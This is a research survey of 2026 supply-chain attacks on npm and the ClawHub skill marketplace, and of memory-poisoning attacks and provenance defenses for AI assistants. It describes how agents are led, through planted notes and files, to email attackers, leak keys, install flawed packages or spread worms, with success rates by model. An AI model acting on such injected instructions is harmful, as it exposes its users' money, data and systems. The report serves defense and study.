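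*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in how the publishing system handled slugs, the short names that identify projects in web addresses. The weakness exposed the 1,500 packages to attack, but this does not mean that anyone had infected them.

Accounts differ on how many packages the AsyncAPI attack infected. The Hacker News (2026) lists four, one with two infected versions, which explains why Raj and Misal count five. These figures count releases, not infected machines. The Hacker News credits the findings to the security companies OX Security, SafeDep, Socket and StepSecurity.

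The AsyncAPI version of Miasma also evaded a recent defense. Korolevski (2026), in *Miasma Worm Returns to npm*, notes that npm version 12 blocks installation scripts by default. This version instead ran when a program loaded the package, then downloaded the main part of the worm. The same four packages had carried malware in an earlier Shai-Hulud attack, so removing the infected versions after that attack had not secured the project.

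### ChainDrop and the return of a known payload

In August 2026, another Shai-Hulud variant, ChainDrop, infected packages that many other packages depend on. According to Heaton, it hid inside the downloadable archives of rebuilt packages and could start when someone opened an infected project in VS Code.

Reports of the attack's size vary. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives more than 400 packages, and Heaton gives 444. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* takes its figure from the security company Aikido. TechRadar's and Muncaster's articles appeared on the same day, so the worm's growth cannot explain the whole difference between their figures. The researchers may have counted different things. The two billion monthly installations measure the packages' normal popularity, and only installations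 of infected versions could have spread the worm.

Malware scanners can also miss known malware. In September, Aikido found a Shai-Hulud payload in four npm releases after a gap of 111 days. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that the payload passed npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users get many of their skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. In an audit reported in February 2026, Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of them included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc.

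Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi made the discovery with help from his OpenClaw assistant, Alex, according to SC Media. Koi wrote its report from Alex's point of view. The audit showed what the marketplace offered but did not establish how many people had followed the instructions.

A person could follow the instructions for the false prerequisite, or an agent with shell access might do so. Neither case required a new kind of attack on the model.

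Researchers have published several other counts.

| Reported by | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
| Bitdefender | About 17% | Skills it analyzed from the first few weeks |
| Researchers tracking ClawHavoc | 1,184 | Skills linked to 12 accounts by February 5 |
| Acronis | More than 575 | Skills described in a November report |

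The Bitdefender figure comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The count of 1,184 comes from VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, a secondhand report that attributes 677 of the skills to a single account. It says that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) summarizes the findings of Acronis, which sells backup and security software. Those skills installed cryptocurrency miners and programs for stealing data and controlling computers remotely. The figures overlap to an unknown extent and cannot show whether the problem grew or shrank.

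By August, attackers were also copying useful skills and adding malicious code in later updates, so a review of the first version would have found nothing wrong. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found one family of such skills with 1.7 million downloads. That figure counts downloads rather than confirmed victims, and people may have downloaded some copies before attackers added the malicious code.

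In September, attackers compromised a plugin that connects OpenClaw to an outside memory service (ClawBeat, *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI*, 2026). Three versions of the plugin ran a password-stealing program when OpenClaw started or the agent recalled a memory. The program also received the text of the user's request. The attackers had reportedly obtained publishing tokens from the project's release system.

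The MemTensor attackers controlled code that ran during memory recall, but ClawBeat reports that they stole passwords and keys, not that they planted false memories. ClawHavoc's main payload was also an information stealer. Both attacks could also have changed the agent's files, because a skill or plugin with an agent's full permissions can edit them. In other cases, the installer for Crustafarianism on Moltbook overwrote the stored instructions in SOUL.md, and SANDWORM_MODE and Miasma changed the settings of coding tools.

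### The theft of one OpenClaw agent's files

Hudson Rock, which sells information about computers infected with data-stealing programs, reported in February 2026 that malware had copied an OpenClaw agent's files from an infected computer. It identified the case from the stolen files and confirmed no other victims in the report.

The malware used a general routine that searches for sensitive file types and folder names, and had no component designed for OpenClaw. The stolen files included SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, the main settings file and the private key that identifies the owner's device. Hudson Rock notes that the memory files probably contained private messages and records of the owner's daily life.

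This was theft rather than tampering, because the report describes no change to the agent's instructions or memories. Restoring the workspace from a backup would not undo the theft.

The stolen credentials could allow later tampering. The settings file contained a token for OpenClaw's gateway, the part of the program that accepts connections. An attacker could use it to control the agent remotely if the gateway was reachable from the internet. The private key could let an attacker sign messages as the owner's device. The owner would need to replace the token, the key and any passwords in the copied notes.

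Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon build modules for stealing files from agents such as OpenClaw. The company has a commercial interest in that prediction, and its evidence was weak, since it came from one theft by general-purpose malware. Later malware did search specifically for AI tools' keys and settings, but this does not show that criminals built the OpenClaw modules Hudson Rock expected.

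### Attacks in October and November 2026

Attackers continued to target programmers who use AI tools during the autumn.

| Date | What the attackers changed | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | A package for using Tensorlake | Detected about 11 minutes after publication |
| October 29 | A Claude Code extension | At most 5,000 Cursor users affected |
| From November 10 | Automated jobs in GitHub repositories | Malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories |

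Tensorlake runs AI agents in isolated environments. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the malware ran outside those environments when a programmer installed the package, so it could steal passwords and AI tools' settings from the programmer's own machine. Unnamed researchers detected the malware. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. The infected version may have been downloaded more than 13 times, because it stayed online for some time after it was detected.

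The malware also monitored stolen GitHub tokens and, under some conditions, could erase the victim's files if a token stopped working. Revoking a token before disconnecting the infected machine could therefore trigger the erasure.

The security company Phorion found a malicious version of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace that supplies extensions for editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the attacker had added code to the start of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added a key that could let the attacker log in to the computer, opened a connection to the attacker's server and set itself to restart with the computer.

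Cursor reported that the extension was available in its marketplace for about 11 hours. Its figure of 5,000 is an upper limit, and the attacker may not have been able to log in to all those machines. On many Macs, an error in the malware kept it from turning on the remote login service. Cursor had no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected. Comparing the extension with an official copy would have revealed the added code, but replacing the extension would not remove the attacker's key or startup program.

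The November campaign has a better count of confirmed infections. Aikido, a code security company, named it wfx-loot and traced it to 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that these accounts submitted test changes to 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, the malware ran and sent out passwords and keys. It also searched for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot tokens, but the report does not describe changes to agents' instructions or memories.

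The attacker usually reversed the malicious change within a minute and deleted the record of the job. Comparing the repository's files before and after the attack might show no difference. Often the only remaining sign was a missing number in the sequence of automated jobs. In some cloud accounts, the malware also changed the access rules so that the attacker could return even after the owner replaced every stolen password. Owners have to find and remove those changes separately in each account.

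## False memories planted in a single assistant

An attacker can change what an assistant does a month later by getting it to read one document and save a false note from it, without installing anything on its owner's computer. The note can be a single sentence, and it can do harm without spreading to other assistants. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites several incidents of such memory poisoning in commercial systems, including one in Google's Gemini that the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in 2025.

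### How an assistant decides what to remember

Dash and colleagues describe four ways for a note to enter long-term memory. A piece of text may contain an instruction to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant or important, which the model applies to whatever it reads. When a conversation grows too long, the summary that replaces it may also be saved to memory. Some agents turn a finished job into a skill for similar jobs later. Except when it follows a direct command, the model selects what to keep, and the material often comes from strangers.

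In ChatGPT, the model saves a memory by calling a tool. Systems such as Mem0 instead use a separate program that picks out facts from the conversation to save, and often rewords them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, note that many published attacks don't account for this step. The program may drop an odd phrase that the attack depends on, or split one planted sentence into two unconnected notes.

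Assistants also differ in how they recall memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT puts all its stored memories into the context, while Mem0 adds only those closest in meaning to the new request.

### A colleague's new address

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) traces one false memory through an office assistant that handles email and calendars. An attacker emails the user, claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant, which monitors the inbox on its own, stores the new address. The false address has no effect until the user asks the assistant to email that colleague. The assistant then looks up the address and sends the message to the attacker.

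The assistant appears to have carried out the user's ordinary request. Deleting the attacker's email at that point wouldn't help, because the assistant is working from its own note. The attacker's message doesn't need to contain an instruction, unlike a worm, which has to include a request to copy itself.

Torres and colleagues gave assistants a simulated working week of legitimate mail and meetings, then tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. The assistants stored the false material about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The storage rate was high mostly because the memory systems save nearly everything they process. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two that transform messages before saving them, fell below 100%.

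ExpeL acted on the false material least often, between 28% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. It stores records of earlier jobs, and Torres and colleagues think the model treats these as examples to learn from rather than established facts. The assistants were research systems adapted for the test and ran on small or inexpensive models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the rates may not apply to commercial products.

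### Companies that asked to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants to promote themselves, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an assistant, and the link contains a prompt telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The study covered two months, according to AI CERTS's trade blog post *Recommendation Poisoning Threatens AI Rankings*.

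The prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a rule against saving instructions from outside documents might not cover it. The user might not notice anything wrong either, because the summary can still be good. According to the notes to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), the aim is to influence what the assistant recommends over time.

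Microsoft's figures are counts of prompts. They show that companies are trying to plant memories in assistants, but not how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether any recommendation changed.

### The access each attack assumes

A company can plant a false memory in an assistant with only a button on its own website, but some research attacks need far more access. Wang and colleagues note that AgentPoison, from 2024, assumes that the attacker can write directly to the memory database. Someone who can do that has already got past the assistant's main protections.

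The MINJA attack needs only ordinary queries, but the attacker has to prepare separate text for each question they want to corrupt. The attacker also has to reach the memory that the victim's agent uses. This is plausible for a team assistant in Slack that keeps one memory for a whole channel, but much less so for a personal assistant.

Wang and colleagues designed their own attack to survive rewording. Its trigger resembles a person's or company's name, because programs that reword notes tend to keep names unchanged. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time, but it works only if the trigger appears again in a later conversation.

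Pulipaka et al. and Torres et al. assume an attacker with less access, who never sees the memory or talks to the assistant and only has to get it to read a document or message. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) studies a later stage, in which the hostile text is already in the agent's files, and leaves open how it got there.

### From one document to a later session

Pulipaka and colleagues tested document attacks on six models from 2026. They used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. The false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk, in 500 pairs, and about later actions, such as how to use a tool, in the other 200. One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticized the ones that failed. The resulting template worked with any document and any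 false memory.

On GPT-5.5, the optimized wording found by the search planted a false preference nearly 100% of the time, compared with only 4% for a simpler attack disguised as a user review. The simpler attack worked 79% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false note about later actions | Acted on the second kind in a related task, once retrieved |
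|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

These saving rates are for models that write their own memories. The rates were lower for every model when a separate program handled memory, and fell to 13.6% for false preferences on Sonnet 4.6.

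The researchers tested the later stages by mixing false memories with genuine ones and opening a new session without the original document. The assistant retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the new task was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the task was unrelated. Over the whole sequence, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related tests for preferences and beliefs, and in 3% to 66% for actions. Its success rate in unrelated tasks never exceeded 5%.

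A false note about where to upload files will therefore rarely come up while the user is planning a holiday. This limits the damage, but also means that weeks of normal behavior are poor evidence that the assistant's memory hasn't been tampered with.

Sonnet resisted the attack mainly because it rarely saved the note. Multiplying its three rates for actions gives 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, which is higher than any success rate the researchers reported for the whole sequence. The stages are evidently not independent, so these products only roughly estimate the overall success rate.

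GPT-5.5 also saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool the way Claude's or Gemini's software does.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried 25 attacks by hand on each of the public websites for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results confirm that the real products are vulnerable but don't show how often a new attack would work.

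### Hostile text already in the files

Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules in the files of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows how often each model carried out the rule in ten trials. The rules were in different files, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | Add code that prints a secret login key | Install a package version with known security flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
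|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The credit card results, which are relevant to Microsoft's findings, show that a stored instruction to favor a company can be highly effective on one model and useless on another. GPT-5.5 rejected the plainly malicious code every time, but a product recommendation looks like something a user might want.

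In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to make agents overwrite these files using outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues reported high saving rates in *Hidden in Memory*, but they tested a memory tool, which exists to accept new notes, whereas these files mostly hold the owner's instructions. They also searched systematically for effective wording, while Gadgil and colleagues made only exploratory attempts.

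A model that identifies a planted rule may still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 identified the credit card rule as a probable injection and ignored it, but usually asked the user before deleting anything. In tests of three consecutive sessions, the rule was still there at the end nine times out of ten. If the user later switched to a cheaper model, that model might follow the rule.

A planted rule can also gain credibility over time. In the same three-session test, Haiku 4.5 added the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. By the last session, the project already contained the code from the first, so the model had an example to copy. GPT-5.2 rarely installed the flawed package, but in one case it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the file with the most authority.

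### Checking each note before storing it

A filter can examine each note before the assistant stores it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026), which shares its title with Wang and colleagues' attack, tested such filters on ten models with 1,227 cases. Some cases used a single openly harmful note. Others used several notes that looked innocent separately but caused harm together, or a note that had no effect until a natural trigger came up, such as the monthly financial report.

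For example, an attacker named Dana Cole might get an assistant to store two false notes on different days. The first reads "Board papers go to our outside editor before we send them". The second reads "Our outside editor is Dana Cole" and gives her email address. Neither note contradicts anything in memory or contains an unusual request. The assistant needs both notes to act, because the first doesn't identify the editor and the second gives no reason to write to her. With both in memory, it would send her the next confidential board paper.

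Gao and colleagues measure this kind of interaction by removing notes and comparing the assistant's answers. Let Δ₁ be the change in the answer after removing the first note, Δ₂ the change after removing the second, and Δ₁₂ the change after removing both. The interaction is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

A change from the harmful answer to the correct one counts as 1, and no change counts as 0. In the board example, removing either note or both prevents the leak, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If one note caused all the harm and the other were irrelevant, Ω would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A filter that examines notes one at a time cannot detect the interaction.

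However, the attack works only if the assistant retrieves both notes together. If each note had an independent 70% chance of being retrieved, both would appear only 49% of the time. With filters in place, 39% of the combined attacks got into memory but failed because the assistant never retrieved all the parts at once. When it did retrieve them all, 84% of the attacks succeeded.

The next table shows how often the assistants gave the attacker's answer, averaged over the ten models.

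| Defense | Single harmful note | Notes that combine | Note that waits for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Check for consistency before storing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each note before storing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Several defenses together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check removed about 89% of the successful attacks that used a single note, but only 56% of those that combined notes and 64% of those with a trigger. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot. Their argument is convincing for combined notes but weaker for triggered ones, since their own example is an instruction to send a hidden copy of each monthly report to an outside address. That instruction is visibly harmful from the start, and a filter could catch it by checking what the agent would do when the report was due.

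A filter could also compare each new note with those already stored. With 1,000 notes in memory, that takes 1,000 comparisons, but finding an attack split across three notes could mean checking the new note against all 499,500 pairs of stored notes. Even then, the filter would need to know who supplied the two board notes, because their text alone cannot show whether Dana Cole is really the editor.

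Filters can miss a single false note as well. Torres and colleagues tested three policies for saving memories. In the middle one, a language model scores each note from 0 to 1 on several scales, and two formulas decide whether to store it:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The policy stores the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, preferences 0.5, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so a changed address that arrives in one has a risk of 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The risk of a contact detail can't exceed 0.1, whatever its source. If the model rates the address as essential for future work, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust, so the policy stores it and could therefore accept the false address in the researchers' own example.

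Under the strictest policy, one model checks each note against a seven-point checklist, then a second model looks for signs that the note manipulated the first. This policy let in 15% of attacks on three of the models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest. Screening notes again when the assistant retrieves them reduced the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. None of the attackers knew about the defenses or tried to evade them.

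A change of tone can be enough to evade detection. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it detected 85% of their attacks that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues tested the same detection method, PromptArmor, with a larger model. It detected 84% of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation and 43% of those without, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

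A warning in the system prompt works well on some models. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such a warning, which reduced the rate at which all six models saved false preferences to 6% or less. When they then searched for new attack wording to get past the warning, the rate rose from 6% to 65% on Kimi-K2.6 but stayed at zero on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### More memory, more poison

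Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, which saves notes more readily. They ran both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and embedded attacks in material such as emails, files and web pages. They first checked whether the agent had saved the false note, then made a related request in a new session.

| Measure | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the false note, average over all attacks | 34% | 67% |
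| Saved a false fact presented without any instruction | 8% | 65% |
| Saved note influenced a later session, average | 17% | 65% |

Unlike OpenClaw, Hermes also supports skills that the agent writes for itself. Averaged over the five kinds of attack that both agents faced, the product of the saving and influence rates is about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's broader policy on what to save, its low threshold for summarizing memory, and its loading of saved notes at the start of every session. They report that OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the model searches for them, but this fits OpenClaw's daily notes better than MEMORY.md, which normally loads automatically.

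Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful also make it easier to poison. An agent that saves preferences without being told, and recalls them without a search, spares the user from repeating them, but it can save and recall an attacker's false memories in the same way. The researchers did not measure how useful either agent was, and the two differ in more than their memory settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much less useful Hermes would be if its owner made it more cautious.

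Torres and colleagues measured usefulness by asking assistants about the simulated working week and giving them tasks based on it. Depending on the model, the strictest policy or the retrieval screen lowered the accuracy of one assistant's answers by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama, even the mildest policy reduced usefulness, because the model tended to reject genuine notes along with false ones. A simulated week contains few of the small personal details that an assistant collects over a year, so a strict filter might reduce usefulness more for a real user.

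## Records of where a memory came from

A filter often cannot detect that a note is false. Provenance offers another test, because a harness can record who supplied a fact even when nobody can verify it. But an assistant usually writes its own notes, so a poisoned note looks like the assistant's own work.

Suppose Ruth's AI assistant handles invoices for a building firm. An attacker sends it a PDF that appears to come from a supplier, Halden Timber, and lists the attacker's bank account as Halden's new one. The assistant summarizes the PDF and saves the account number in its memory. Three weeks later, Ruth asks the assistant to pay Halden's latest invoice, and it retrieves the saved number.

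| Check | What it establishes | Result for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nobody has changed the note since the assistant saved it | Passes |
| Signature | The assistant wrote the note | Passes |
| Lineage | Which earlier material the note came from | Stops the payment if the record still links the note to the PDF |
| Restricted authority | Whether the note's origin entitles it to direct a payment | Stops the payment until trusted sources or Ruth confirm the account, if the origin label is right |

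The hash and the signature are both correct. They show that an authorized writer saved exactly this text, just as the provenance records of the infected AsyncAPI packages correctly named the project's own workflow.

### How MemLineage traces a note to its sources

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that signs every entry and records its parents, the earlier entries that were in the context when the assistant wrote it. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new entry. The system stores a fingerprint of every entry in a log that permits additions but no silent deletions.

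Entries also have a trust level, from 0 for material from the user to 3 for material from outside, so a higher number means less trust. Let c be the new note, p a parent, w(p, c) the parent's weight and τ a threshold. Then

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the Halden note has two parents: the PDF, with level 3 and weight 0.8, and an older note from Ruth, with level 0 and weight 0.4. Both parents count, so the new note gets level 3. The harness attaches this label whenever it puts the note in the context. If the model then requests a transfer to the account, a gate outside the model reads the label and blocks the transfer. The assistant can still use the note to answer a question about Halden.

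Ouyang and Hou prove that an "untrusted" label survives any number of summaries if every link in the chain has a weight above a threshold, τ. Long chains make that condition harder to meet. In one of their tests, the weight falls by 30% at each link, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four links and is lost at the fifth. A lower threshold would preserve it but also restrict more harmless notes.

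The system can set the weights in three ways. The simplest is to give everything the assistant retrieved a weight of 1. The system can also use a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, or it can measure how strongly the assistant's model attended to each parent, which requires access to that model's internals.

The main test used the simplest method and a simulation with scripted behavior instead of a live model. All three attacks succeeded without a defense. Signatures alone stopped only the attack whose author had no registered key, while MemLineage stopped all three. These results confirm that the rules work as designed, but not that a real system would identify every note's sources. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful tool call in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

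### How a summary can lose the mark of its source

When no parent's weight exceeds τ, MemLineage labels the new note as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by manipulating the judge model into scoring every parent low. They put the judged text in a protected format to make that harder, and note that a cautious owner could make "untrusted" the default.

A network failure might also leave the Halden note marked as trusted. If the program cannot reach the judge, it assigns a low weight. Ouyang and Hou describe this as the safe response, but under their own rule a low weight removes the parent from consideration.

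In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) uses the term "laundering" for any step that hides a note's untrusted origin, and describes three such steps. The assistant may rewrite the PDF in its own words, so that the note looks harmless and the link to the PDF disappears. A trusted tool, such as the firm's document search, may return the attacker's text as its own output. The attacker may also plant the same account number in several places, so that each copy seems to confirm the others.

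Louck argues that a defense is unsound if it relies on a note's wording or recorded links, because laundering can change both. This argument is strong against a judge that has to estimate influence, but weaker against MemLineage's simplest method, which links a summary to everything the assistant has just retrieved, regardless of wording.

That method may have a different gap, because by default the program takes the list of parents from the most recent search. If the assistant read the PDF, searched for something else and then saved the note, the PDF might not be on the list.

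### Authority that depends on origin

Louck's remedy, called TMA-NM, labels each piece of text by the channel it arrived through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source. Text from outside may not direct an action with consequences, such as a payment. The same restriction applies to anything derived from it, and a tool's output is only as trusted as the tool's least trusted input.

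Ruth's assistant could therefore save the new account number and repeat it, but the note would not authorize it to pay into that account. The payment would need either confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's supplier register and the bank, or Ruth's own approval. Her approval would cover one payment of a stated amount to a stated account, so an attacker could not substitute another account afterwards.

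The two sources have to actually be independent. Louck simulated attackers who had compromised two trusted sources that shared an upstream system. Only counting sources let 67% of the attacks through, while checking for shared systems stopped them all. Attackers who compromised two separate sources still succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third source stopped them.

However, the two-source rule applies only to values from untrusted material. A value that comes directly from a trusted tool needs no confirmation. If the attacker had changed Halden's account in the supplier register, the assistant could have paid the new account without asking anyone.

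### What the machine-checked proof covers

Louck described the system in TLA+, a formal language for specifying how a system can behave, and used a program to check every state the specification allows. The model had three memory slots, allowed at most two sessions and required two trusted sources. No untrusted note authorized an action without the required confirmation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

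The same program found violations when the gate relied on wording or recorded links instead. Outside text could enter memory, the agent could paraphrase it, and the paraphrase could then authorize an action. Removing the origin labels also led to a violation.

To address larger systems, the program also started from every state that satisfied the safety condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step would break the condition. Louck argues by hand that this result holds for any number of notes and sessions, but leaves a machine-checked proof to future work.

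The proof also assumes correct origin labels. In the proof, a paraphrase changes a note's wording and links but not its origin label. In a real assistant, though, a summary is a new entry, and the harness has to determine which label it inherits. Louck acknowledges that the harness could miss an account number that the model assembled in its context from several untrusted fragments.

### The benchmark behind the 0% result

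Louck compared TMA-NM with three other kinds of defense on eight models. The table gives the share of attacks that led to a harmful action, with the three kinds of laundering averaged.

| Defense | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging the note's content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing recorded links | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking information within one session only | 84% | 68% |
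| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

No attacks succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 trials of each kind of laundering, so the true success rate in these scenarios is probably below 2%. But the harness supplied the correct origin labels, and Louck attributes the zero success rate to where the decision is made. The benchmark mainly confirms that the gate follows its rule, because a gate that refuses every uncorroborated value labeled as untrusted will stop all of these attacks whenever the labels are right.

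The 47% is not a measured failure rate for MemLineage, because Louck wrote the competing defenses. The version that traces links assumed that a summary had already lost its link to the source, and it allowed the action by default, as MemLineage does. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter version that refused when the source was unclear stopped all attacks through summaries. It still allowed 74% of attacks repeated by a trusted tool, and it blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear.

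A test on Mem0 is more informative because Mem0 rewords notes, and the labels had to survive that. Louck kept them in a separate record that Mem0 could not edit. Attacks succeeded in 50% of trials without a defense and in none of 96 trials with TMA-NM. In another test, where assistants made several tool calls before acting, TMA-NM reduced the attack success rate from 62% to zero.

### Taint tracking across a whole agent

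Both designs are forms of taint tracking, which marks data from an untrusted source and passes the mark to everything derived from it. Zha and Wang apply the idea to all of an agent's stored files, aiming to stop worms.

In the sequence of write, read and action, a write counts as tainted if its text came from an attacker or from a model that had already read untrusted material. A read counts as exposed if it gives the text to the model or to another component that makes decisions. It does not count as exposed if an ordinary program inspects the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or a hash. Changing a configuration file counts as a high-risk action, as does running a command or sending a message.

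Zha and Wang found 31 files in three frameworks. The harness loaded 26 of them into the part of the context reserved for the user's request and 5 into the system prompt. Models complied more often with hostile text in the user's part. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat this text as a direct command and give more weight to text near the end of the context. Scheduled task lists are especially exposed because the harness loads them at regular intervals without anyone asking. A hash check that covers only AGENTS.md and SOUL.md would miss tampering with these lists.

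In controlled tests, a worm planted with one message spread through three agents on each framework and through a chain that crossed frameworks, with no further human action. Ordinary permission controls gave only partial protection. An infected agent that lacked permission to send messages stayed infected but could not spread the worm, while one that lacked permission to write files could spread the worm but not store it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented much of the agent's normal work.

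Zha and Wang therefore propose a defense called RTW-A, with a separate rule for each kind of material.

| Material | Rule |
|---|---|
| Configuration files | The agent cannot change them while it is running |
| Ordinary work files | The model cannot read a tainted file while it is still able to take high-risk actions |
| Long-term memory | New notes wait in a separate store, and only entries in a fixed format from an allowed source can move to trusted memory |
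| Web pages, mail and messages | The model can read them, but then loses the ability to take high-risk actions |

The model cannot remove its own restrictions. They end when the harness clears the context or a check outside the model approves the material. Trusted memory excludes instructions written as free text, and its entries expire.

### The theorem and its assumptions

For an ordinary file f, the second rule permits only operations in the order

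R\* W\*

where R is an exposed read, W is a tainted write, and the asterisk means "any number of times, including none". The model can read the file until untrusted text enters it. After that, the agent can go on writing to the file, but the model cannot read it with its full powers.

By the theorem, an attacker's text cannot pass through the full sequence of tainted write, exposed read and high-risk action under RTW-A, however many agents or files are involved. The proof has two cases. If the text comes back through a file, the harness blocks the read. If it first arrives in a web page or message, the harness allows the read but blocks the high-risk action that would follow.

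The result depends on several assumptions:

- The harness controls every exposed read and every high-risk action.
- Labels last between sessions and stay with a file when somebody renames it.
- The system starts from files that the owner has verified.
- Everything the model writes after reading untrusted material counts as tainted.
- Only a mechanism outside the model can clear a label.

The first assumption is hard to meet for an agent such as OpenClaw, because its plugins run inside the harness with the harness's full powers. A plugin that read a file directly and passed the text to the model would bypass the rule. The theorem also assumes that the harness refuses high-risk actions outright, but the defense lets an owner approve them, so a worm could complete the sequence if the owner approved the wrong request.

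Zha and Wang tested the defense on one of the three frameworks and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt legitimate work. They do not say how many trials or tasks the test included. They also withheld the hostile text, the policy settings and the measurements of how much the defense slows the agent. They describe compliance with planted text only as "high" for the user's part of the context and "lower" for the system prompt, and leave the rate for each file to a later version. Other researchers can check the theorem's logic, but they cannot yet judge from published figures how well the defense works or how much it slows the agent.

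### What ordinary logs reveal

Many companies don't record where an agent's memories came from, but do log each tool the agent calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests whether such a log would show an assistant retrieving a poisoned memory before acting on it.

Whether the log showed a retrieval depended on how the assistant read its memory. When the assistant had to call a tool to read it, the log showed a retrieval before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. In another experiment, the harness selected the memory and put it in the context itself. The log showed a retrieval of the poisoned memory in none of those 141 successful attacks, compared with all 80 when the assistant searched for the memory with a tool.

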